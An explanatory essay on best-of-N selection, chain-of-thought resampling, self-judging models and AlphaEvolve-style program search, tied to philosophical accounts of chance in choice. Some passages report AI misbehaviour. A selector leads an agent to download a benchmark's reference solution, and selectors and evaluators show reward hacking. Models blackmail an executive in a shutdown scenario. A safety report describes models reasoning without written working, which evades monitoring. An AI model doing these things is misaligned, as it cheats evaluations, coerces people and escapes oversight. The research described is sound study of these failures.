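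The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the quality of the answer, drawing more candidates never lowers the expected quality of the selected answer. More candidates can lower it when errors are larger for bad answers, and one sign of such errors is a wider spread of scores among incorrect answers. Yano's 71% is the share of cases where accuracy should eventually fall, but in many of them the fall may come far beyond 32 samples.

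The same problem occurs in robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies best-of-N to models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As N grew, the selector increasingly picked movements whose predicted scores were too high. One remedy, tested at N = 75, was to draw the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. This resembles the randomised selector that would suit Kane's account, but its purpose is to rely less on a score that may be wrong, not to leave a choice open. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations of the safety constraints.

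### Choosing an agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent works in steps, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. One way to apply best-of-N is to let the agent attempt the whole task several times and have a separate scorer pick the best attempt. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports a test of this on Terminal-Bench, a set of hard tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker Google model, picked one. The success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini's choices achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

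This works on a benchmark, where five copies of the same computer are easy to set up. It is much less practical on someone's own machine, where the first attempt may already have changed or deleted files. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore select individual actions within a single attempt. At each turn, one language model proposes 4 or 8 possible actions. A second model reads the task, everything that has happened so far and the proposals, but not the reasoning behind them. It picks the proposal most likely to make progress and explains its choice in a sentence or two. The system executes only that action, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn.

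The selector doesn't have to be perfect for this to help. Measure each proposal by the chance that the generator would finish the task if it took that action and then carried on alone. Let $g$ be the amount by which the best of the N proposals beats an average one, and let $e$ be the amount lost because the selector sometimes picks a worse proposal. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the pair will do at least as well as the generator alone if, averaged over the situations the pair gets into,

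$$e \le g.$$

For instance, the chance of finishing might be 50% after an average proposal, 62% after the best one and 56% after the one the selector picks. Then $g$ is 12 points and $e$ is 6, so selection helps but achieves only half the possible gain.

The experiment used two generators, Qwen3.6-35B and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B, and two selectors, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each combination of generator and selector attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times, for 356 attempts per combination. The last column shows how much text the generator and selector wrote together, compared with the generator working alone.

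| Generator | Selector | N | Attempts passed | Average turns | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | none | 1 | 169 (47%) | 65 | 1× |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi K3 | 4 | 189 (53%) | 41 | 5.2× |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi K3 | 8 | 207 (58%) | 34 | 8.2× |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 187 (53%) | 40 | 5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 186 (52%) | 34 | 8.7× |
| K2-Horizon | none | 1 | 261 (73%) | 70 | 1× |
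| K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 | 4 | 278 (78%) | 41 | 3.6× |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 | 8 | 275 (77%) | 34 | 5.6× |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | 277 (78%) | 41 | 3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8 | 271 (76%) | 37 | 6.3× |

Every combination beat the generator alone. Qwen3.6 gained 5 to 11 percentage points and K2-Horizon gained 3 to 5. With 356 attempts in each setting, chance could account for a few points, so the result for K2-Horizon is less certain. Two proposals did about as well as one, and going from 4 to 8 clearly helped in only one of the four pairings, Qwen3.6 with Kimi K3.

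### How the agents behaved differently

Bhandari and colleagues compared the selectors' picks with random picks from the same proposals. The selectors favoured actions that edited a file or ran a test, and avoided ones that only read files or that the system could not run. They also favoured longer actions that chained several commands together, which is partly why attempts took 40% to 50% fewer turns. The drop in turns therefore overstates how much less work the agents did.

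In one task, the agent had a compiled program and had to write a C program that did the same thing. On its own, K2-Horizon failed all four times and never wrote the required file. With selection, the agent had worked out the program's method by turn 47. Six of its eight proposals for that turn kept analysing the original program, one checked whether Python was installed, and one started writing the new program. Kimi K3 picked the last one, and the attempt succeeded. K2-Horizon could evidently write the program, but at that point it was much more likely to do something else.

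Selection reduced a different kind of failure in each generator. Without selection, 4.2% of K2-Horizon's attempts ended because it filled its context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. With selection, at most 1.1% ended this way, though its share of wrong submissions hardly changed. For Qwen3.6, wrong submissions fell from 45% of attempts to 35% with eight proposals.

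Bhandari and colleagues also used a language model to check 360 attempts at 36 of the harder tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. It found that K2-Horizon got stuck repeating a failed action in 24% of attempts when working alone and in 10% with four proposals. For Qwen3.6 the figures were 42% and 26%. Even among failed attempts, those with selection had fewer faults on average, with 2.7 against 3.9 for K2-Horizon and 6.8 against 8.9 for Qwen3.6. The judge was a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the selectors, so its ratings may have been biased towards choices it would have made itself. The comparison with random picks avoids this problem because it used fixed rules to sort commands.

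### Shortcuts and mistakes

Selecting for progress might favour cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. Bhandari and colleagues used the same judge model to check all 2,300 successful attempts for cheating. It flagged 17 in total, or 0.9% of the successes without selection and 0.7% of those with it.

In one of the 17, the task was ambiguous, and the selector, either Kimi K3 or DeepSeek (it is unclear from the account which), picked a command meant to reach the benchmark's public code, because the code probably defined the expected answer. It kept picking similar commands until the agent had downloaded and read the reference solution.

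The check is reassuring about cheating on the benchmark, but it is weak evidence of how often the selectors preferred a bad action to a good one, because those errors would mostly show up in failed attempts, which the check left out. One such failure was on a task that involved merging user data from three sources. The instructions called for a report that labelled its entries "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Qwen3.6 passed all four times on its own. When Kimi K3 chose among eight proposals, six used the correct labels, but five of those wrote the script without running it. Kimi K3 favored proposals that also ran the script, and it rejected the sixth because it expected that script to crash. It picked a proposal that labelled the entries "a", "b" and "c", and that script crashed. The agent repaired the script, tested the report against its own wrong labels and submitted it.

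This is small-scale reward hacking, as the term applies to best-of-N. Running a script straight away is usually a sign of good work, but here it led the selector to choose a wrong answer.

### What the stronger model contributed

Both selectors were much better at these tasks than the generators they were paired with. Working alone, Kimi K3 passes about 88% of Terminal-Bench attempts. Bhandari and colleagues give DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate as 82% in one place and 90% in another. On either figure, each selector would have done better alone than any of the pairs did.

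Choosing among proposals often took more computation than having one model work alone would have. Qwen3.6 wrote about 50,000 tokens per attempt when it worked alone, while Kimi K3 wrote 89,000 tokens per attempt to choose among four proposals per turn. These figures count only what the models wrote, and the selector also had to read the whole record at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach, and suggest using selection at only a few turns.

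The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from selection itself and how much from the guidance of a better model. The selector could only pick one of the generator's eight proposals each turn, which conveys at most 3 bits of information. It couldn't write commands or explain anything to the generator. Over an average attempt of 34 turns, Kimi K3 could give Qwen3.6 at most about 100 bits of guidance, less than it takes to store a short sentence. Qwen3.6 still passed 38 more attempts out of 356.

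Bhandari and colleagues did not try a selector weaker than the generator. The test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that a weaker selector can still help, at least when it judges finished attempts. *Mid-Harness* (2026) studies the same turn-by-turn method with smaller generators. In some tests a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made the selection, and in others the generator picked among its own proposals.

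## Language models that sample their reasoning and judge their own answers

In best-of-N, one model usually writes the candidates and another selects one, but a single language model can do both. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that may run to thousands of words, and then gives its answer. It samples the steps token by token, so two runs on the same question can produce different steps and different answers. The same model can then compare the answers from several runs and pick one.

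The sampled steps resemble Dennett's considerations more closely than finished candidates do. Unlike a losing candidate, a step in a chain of thought stays in the text from which the model computes its later tokens, so it can affect the answer much as consideration G would have affected Jones's choice of job. If $q$ is the question, $c$ a possible chain of thought and $a$ an answer, the model's chance of giving that answer is

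$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_c P(c\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,c).$$

The first factor is the chance of writing that chain, and the second is the chance of the answer once the chain is complete. When a finished chain makes one answer nearly certain, the second factor plays the same role as the function $f$ that mapped Jones's considerations to her decision.

Jones's generator was separate from her judgement, though. A reasoning model samples everything from one process, including the considerations, the weighing of them and the statement that it is time to answer. Chance could affect the outcome at any of these points, and experiments are needed to find out where it does.

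### Winding back the chain

Researchers routinely rewind language models the way James imagined rewinding the universe. They keep the text up to some point, have the model continue from there many times with fresh random draws, and count how often it reaches each final answer. If the answers vary when the model restarts just before a step but agree when it restarts just after, that step determined the answer.

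Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this for single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question they generated one response and, at every token in it, found the alternatives that had at least a 5% chance of appearing there. They then completed the text 30 times from each alternative, which took about a million tokens per question.

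One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the model reached the name, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then it wrote "Mia", and the continuations converged on Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. The model then credited her with a film she had not appeared in. A statistical test found at least one such abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. The figure was 27% to 43% on four sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, and zero on a simple task about coin flips.

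Some of the decisive tokens were trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether an opening bracket or the word "by" came next. In Dennett's model, chance affects a decision by supplying considerations, but here a bracket produced by chance can change the answer without supplying any reason for it. Bigelow and colleagues remark that a person who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to match, whereas a language model might.

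Reasoning models often go back on what they have written, so a slip need not be final. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one sentence at a time. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence the researchers drew 100 continuations and measured

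$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid T_i)\,\big\|\,p(A\mid S_i)\,\big],$$

the divergence between the final answers that followed the original sentence $S_i$ and those that followed a sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or reversed an earlier step shifted the answers most. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but shifted them less, probably because the plan had already made those calculations likely.

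One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The chain began with 20, and the chance of a correct final answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Sentence 13 proposed converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, and

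$$\lfloor\log_2 419{,}430\rfloor+1=19.$$

The model then noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic and found the leading zero.

Sentence 13 is an idea about what to try next and contains no part of the answer. In reruns that had a different idea at that point, the model was much more likely to get the problem wrong. This is about as close as these experiments come to Jones's consideration G. But Bogdan and colleagues deliberately picked problems on which the model's success varied, so their results show where chance settles an answer when it does, but not how often it does.

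### How early the answer settles

Bogdan and colleagues treated an answer as settled once more than 98% of continuations agreed on it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) instead cut the chain of reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They tested three models on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that jump was 4.6 times as large as the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's chain, depending on the questions, while in Google's gemma-4 it often came only 13% to 23% of the way through.

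After the jump the models kept writing, often in language that suggests doubt or rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the later part of the chain, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the earlier part. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote between 41% and 52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer. Jones's choice depended partly on when she stopped deliberating, but in these chains much of the text that looks like further deliberation comes after the answer is mostly settled.

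In tests reported in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of correct answers were available after the first step of reasoning. The model was right 2% of the time when given no steps from a correct chain of reasoning, 27% with two, 77% with four and 99% with the whole chain.

Making a model answer at once also shows only what it would say now, which may differ from what it would say if it continued. Right after sentence 13 of the binary problem, the model had become likely to reach the right answer but could not yet give it. The opposite can also happen. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model rewrite the rest. On problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b returned to its first answer 88% of the time when that answer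 was correct, but only 43% of the time when it was wrong.

So more than half of the wrong answers changed after the point where Scalena and colleagues found the same model's answers settling. But Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence in the correct answer, while Iwase and colleagues averaged over problems on which the model had given both right and wrong answers. Together the studies suggest that correct answers tend to settle early, while many wrong ones still depend on draws made near the end.

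### Considerations that tilt a decision

A mathematics problem has one right answer, whereas Jones had to weigh conflicting reasons. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a case more like Jones's. A small model, Qwen3-8B, read a résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate for a mid-level computing job. The researchers used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied; it favoured an interview 46% of the time on average. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of each résumé and resampled each chain once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance that the model would favour an interview.

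For one résumé, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points, apparently because this was irrelevant to the job. For a third, mentioning experience managing teams, projects and budgets raised it by 3.6 points. These effects are modest compared with that of consideration G, which would have reversed Jones's decision on its own. A shift of 7.5 points changes the outcome in about one run in thirteen. The smallest effects may be noise, since even "Okay, let's see" moved the chance by anything from −1.6 to +2.0 points.

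The researchers also varied the ethnicity and gender suggested by the candidate's name. Chains of this kind almost never mention either, but the name changed which considerations the model wrote down. For names suggesting a Black woman rather than a White man, differences in the chains' sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect on the decision. The name influenced the decision without being a reason for it, like the smell of baking in Baron's shopping mall.

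A second experiment traced how such an influence builds up over a chain of reasoning. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 chains that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied increasingly long portions of them into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, rather than at any one sentence. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it was less likely to reconsider. The hint affected the model's generator much as Dennett thought education affects a person's, though only for a single question.

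Sentences that look like reasons can also have little effect on what a model does. Macar and colleagues tested four models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant that is about to be shut down learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and the four tested sometimes wrote about the importance of their own survival. Models often repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. Removing the talk of survival made almost no difference to whether the model went on to blackmail, but removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

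Sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the chain, such as expressions of doubt, had little effect either. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Unlike the considerations Jones weighed, a sentence in a chain of thought may play no part in the decision. The chain may also leave out something that influenced the decision.

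### Reasoning that leaves no chain

The last possibility is becoming more important. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models.

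Resampling can't show which reasoning steps mattered if the model never wrote them down. Between one token and the next, the network's computation is essentially deterministic, and sampling affects only which token comes out. If a model solves a problem entirely within that computation, chance doesn't help determine which considerations it uses. Chance enters only when the answer is sampled. Kane put chance at this final stage, though Dennett did not want it there. For an easy problem this hardly matters, because nearly all the probability is on one answer.

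### Selection by counting

The simplest way to choose among several answers from one model is to take the most common. Researchers call this self-consistency or majority voting. If the model's N runs give answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$, the system returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each run that gave answer $a$. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each run has a 60% chance of being correct. The majority is then correct 79% of the time with 15 runs and 98% with 101. If each run has a 40% chance, those figures become 21% and 2%. With a perfect selector, extra samples can only help, but with voting they make things worse whenever a wrong answer is the model's favourite. When the wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can win with much less than half the votes.

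Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, point out that voting ignores the reasoning that produced each answer. A careful derivation and a lucky guess count equally. It is as if Jones deliberated a hundred times, forgot her reasons each time, and took the job she had chosen most often. Her choice would depend much less on luck, because a large enough vote nearly always comes out the same way, but it would be no wiser than her usual judgement. Kim and colleagues trained a selector that uses the model's internal activity for all the candidates together. With 64 candidates, it improved accuracy by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

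Iwase and colleagues stay closer to counting. They restart each chain from the three-quarter mark and give more weight to an answer that comes up again. Suppose there is one correct and one wrong answer, a share $\pi$ of first runs are correct, and correct and wrong answers recur with probabilities $r_C$ and $r_W$. A restart that changes the answer adds equal weight to both sides and cancels out. The correct answer therefore wins a large vote if $\pi r_C>(1-\pi)r_W$, which means

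$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

For the larger gpt-oss-120b on AIME problems, the average rates were 95.5% and 61.7%, which would put the threshold at 39% instead of the 50% that plain voting needs. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, the rates were 66.0% and 22.3%, which would put it at 25%. Across five models and four sets of problems, the method typically matched the best accuracy of plain voting with less than a quarter of the tokens. It favors answers that survive a second draw, which is a useful sign of good reasoning, but no part of the system examines the reasoning itself.

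### The model as its own judge

Counting doesn't work when every answer is different, as with computer programs. The system can instead ask the model which of its own answers is best. The obvious way is to have it score each one from 1 to 10. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had the model look at two answers side by side and score both. If answers $i$ and $j$ receive scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison has the weight

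$$w_{ij}=\max\!\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,\tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small minimum. A win by 9 to 3 therefore counts for much more than a win by 6 to 5. Each answer's rating is its weighted share of wins, with a tie worth half.

Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so V1 compares only some of the pairs. It first compares every answer a few times, then pairs answers with similar ratings, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do. With 48 comparisons on one set of programming problems, this was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than pairing at random.

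When gpt-oss-20b chose among 16 candidate answers by comparing them in pairs instead of scoring each one separately, its accuracy on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 66.1% to 73.3%. Its accuracy on problems from HMMT, a mathematics tournament, rose by 10 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained about 7 points on each. Comparing in pairs takes more computation, but it was also more accurate when both methods used the same number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming problems with paired comparisons and 33% with separate scores.

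Singh and colleagues also ran a test on 300 real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by scoring each fix separately solved 28.3%, and choosing by comparing fixes with each other solved 33.3%. The judge saw only the bug description and the proposed changes, and could not run any code.

Scoring each answer separately worked less well than comparing answers, partly because the model gave too many answers full marks. In one programming problem, only 4 of 16 candidates were correct, but 12 received 10 out of 10, and the system chose one that was too slow to pass. In another, the only correct program scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10, but the correct program won every comparison. Singh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to approve their own answers, even wrong ones. Comparison removes the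 effect of any bias that applies equally to all candidates, because equal leniency doesn't change their order.

Selection helps less when the model judges its answers with the same mistaken belief it used to write them. Suppose a model wrongly believes Mia Sara was born in 1972. Two answers that rely on that date will look equally sound, and an answer with the right actress may look worse than either. People face a version of this problem, since a prejudice can keep a consideration from occurring to Jones and also make her dismiss it if it does. The main experiments on V1 don't show how much a model loses by judging its own work instead of another model's, because they keep the same model as judge and change only how it compares the answers.

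The danger became more visible when Singh and colleagues trained one model both to write programs and to judge them, rewarding it for correct programs and accurate judgements. Without safeguards, the model could learn to give every program a middling score, which was never very wrong but didn't reflect the program's quality. It could also learn to write empty programs, because it could easily recognise them as failures and earn the reward for accurate judgement. Singh and colleagues describe this as collusion between the generator and the judge, though it requires no intention.

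They fixed the first problem by rewarding a judgement only if it was within 0.2 of the truth, on a scale where 0 is wrong and 1 is correct. They fixed the second by training the judge only on pairs that included at least one correct program. The model's single-attempt accuracy on CodeContests was 8.7 points higher than after ordinary training on writing programs alone. Both fixes relied on knowing which programs were correct, which they determined by running the programs against tests, not by using the model's own judgement.

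## Search with an automatic checker, and training on what passes

Running a program against tests shows whether it works, so no model has to rate it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses this kind of check to guide a long search. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for later proposals.

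### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The method comes from FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can pick from a grid without any three lying on a line. With three positions in each of eight dimensions, the grid has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ points, and the largest cap set then known had 496. The researchers wrote a short program that keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line, and the language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities. Every output was therefore a valid cap set, so the evaluator only had to count its points.

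FunSearch drew about a million samples from a model with fixed weights, changing only the prompts. Each prompt contained two earlier programs, the worse one first, and the model wrote a third. To pick the earlier programs, FunSearch grouped programs with the same test results and drew a group at random, applying the softmax formula to the groups' scores instead of token scores. The temperature $T$ fell as the collection of programs grew, and periodically reset. If one group scores 10 and another 9, FunSearch picks the better one 73% of the time at $T = 1$ and 98% of the time at $T = 0.25$. Selection inside the loop is therefore partly random, as in the randomised selector that would suit Kane's account, but the randomness is meant to give weaker programs some chance of leading to better ones. At the end, the user takes the program with the highest score.

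FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in only 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of finding one. Which runs succeeded depended largely on chance, but one success was enough because anyone can check that the 512 points form a cap set.

AlphaEvolve works on whole files of code instead of one short function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The user provides a starting program, with marks around the parts that may change, and a function that scores any version of it. In each round, the system picks one stored program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model replies with specific replacements for parts of the code. The system makes the replacements, runs the scoring function on the new program, and stores the program with its score. It runs easy tests first, so that it spends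 little computation on hopeless programs.

Novikov and colleagues also tested a version of AlphaEvolve without stored programs, in which the model got the same starting program every time. This is close to ordinary best-of-N. With the same computing budget, it did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Much of AlphaEvolve's success therefore came from building on earlier selections, not just from making many attempts.

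### What the evaluator could measure

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes $4^3 = 64$ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with $7^2 = 49$. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Among methods that can, AlphaEvolve's was the first improvement in 56 years for matrices of ordinary or complex numbers.

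AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. The evaluator ran each search program from several random seeds and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers, so that an only approximately correct method would not pass. This score is very close to what the researchers wanted, but it could not show whether 47 multiplications would be enough, or whether the new method would save time on a real computer, where additions and memory access also take time.

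In another application, the score measured the goal less directly. Google's data centres must assign each job to a machine, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for ranking the machines that could take a job. The evaluator tested candidate formulas in a simulator on records of past workloads, so it could not measure how they would perform on future ones. Engineers therefore tested the chosen formula on recent workloads that the search had not used before putting it into service. It recovered idle capacity averaging 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

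Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that the company regularly uses it to design AI chips and that it made a logistics company's routes 10.4% more efficient. Several open-source systems now use the same kind of loop. One of them, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

### A fixed test can still be the wrong one

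The reward models discussed earlier learn to predict quality. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which small errors in scoring unfinished text add up as the text gets longer. AlphaEvolve's evaluator instead usually applies a fixed rule that people wrote, though users can add a language model's ratings for qualities like simplicity.

But a fixed rule can have loopholes, so reward hacking can happen even without a learned scorer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can test this only at a finite number of points. A function that dips below zero between those points passes the test without solving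 the problem.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, measured a similar problem in four open-source systems. They rescored programs that the systems had written for programming contests, using hidden tests. Two systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their gains on the visible tests did not carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

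The test is also fixed only during a search, and people rewrite it between runs. One problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than a count of touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

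Formal proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step and either accepts the proof or rejects it. A bare yes or no gives this kind of search little to build on, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered finding proofs outside FunSearch's scope for that reason. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a proof checker after the search. They were looking for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids with $p$ positions per dimension, where $p$ is a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction of size

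$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. When $p = 5$, this is 53 of the 125 points. The evaluator had tried each construction on many large primes, but no number of trials could show that it would work for all of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

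### How much do earlier selections settle?

Each selection in AlphaEvolve changes what the model sees next, as it does when a selector picks an agent's actions turn by turn. Pelleriti and colleagues tested how much the prompt determines the result. They rewound 36 searches to just before they produced a new best program, then gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical replay scored 76% as high as the original.

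They conclude that the same prompt can broadly reproduce the gain, though not the program. The 76% figure doesn't quite show this, because the prompt already contained good programs. If the best of them scored 90% as high as the new one, a replay that reached 76% would be worse than a program already in the prompt. The breakthroughs may therefore have depended more on luck than the 76% suggests.

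Most draws did not lead to the winning program. In runs of 100 rounds, that program was typically only four to six changes away from the starting program. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. On mathematical problems, many later gains came from adjusting numbers. The researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only their numerical settings, with 24 tests each. Thirteen of them then did at least as well as the final program from the same run.

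### Training on what passes

AlphaEvolve's search doesn't change its language model, but selection can change a model if its developers train it on the samples that pass. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an influential early version of this method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), on arithmetic and common-sense questions with known answers. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers keep the chains that end in the right answer, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the newly trained model until it stops improving.

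A model learns nothing this way from questions it always gets wrong. For those, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had produced it without help.

The STaR experiments used GPT-J, a small model by today's standards. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored about 37% when given only a few worked examples and 60% after ordinary training on the answers. With STaR, it reached 72.5%, almost the same as a model 30 times its size trained on the answers alone.

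The filter checks only the answer, though. Each question had five options, so a guess is right one time in five. Suppose the model reasons soundly on 40 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 60. About 12 of the guesses will pass, so the model will train on about 52 chains, and 12 of those (23%) will contain bad reasoning.

*AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes later methods that return to the original model before each round of training, as STaR did, from those that continue training the latest model. In both, earlier selections affect later rounds because the latest model generates the new samples. The joint training in V1 that improved a model's programs also relied on rewarding programs that passed their tests.

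Training on what passes can also make a model's attempts less varied. Suppose a model has several methods for solving a kind of problem and uses method $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that the method passes with probability $s_i$. If retraining exactly reproduces the mix of methods among the samples that passed, then after $t$ rounds the model uses method $i$ with probability

$$\frac{p_i\,s_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j p_j\,s_j^{\,t}}.$$

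Suppose a model starts out using two methods equally often, one that passes 90% of the time and another that passes 60%. After ten rounds of training on the attempts that pass, it uses the first method 98% of the time, and its average pass rate has risen from 75% to 89%. But it has become less likely to solve problems that require the second method. Before training, 16 attempts at such a problem would almost certainly have included that method at least once. After ten rounds, the chance is only 24%.

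Real training doesn't copy proportions so exactly, but developers try to limit such effects. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists B-STaR, a variant that balances trying new approaches against using ones that already work. AlphaEvolve stores varied programs for the same reason. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. This may be because learning only from successes gives a model little practice at recognising when it is likely to fail.

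### Who does the shaping?

Dennett said that moral education can change the odds of which considerations come to mind without fixing them. Retraining likewise changes the probabilities from which a model samples without fixing what it will produce. AlphaEvolve's stored programs influence the model only while it is being shown them as examples. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, which would make their influence last.

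The comparison with Dennett works partly because other people provide most of a person's education. Mele's idea is more demanding, because his agents shape the odds of their later choices through their earlier ones. A model trained with STaR writes the reasoning it later learns from, so it might seem to be shaping itself.

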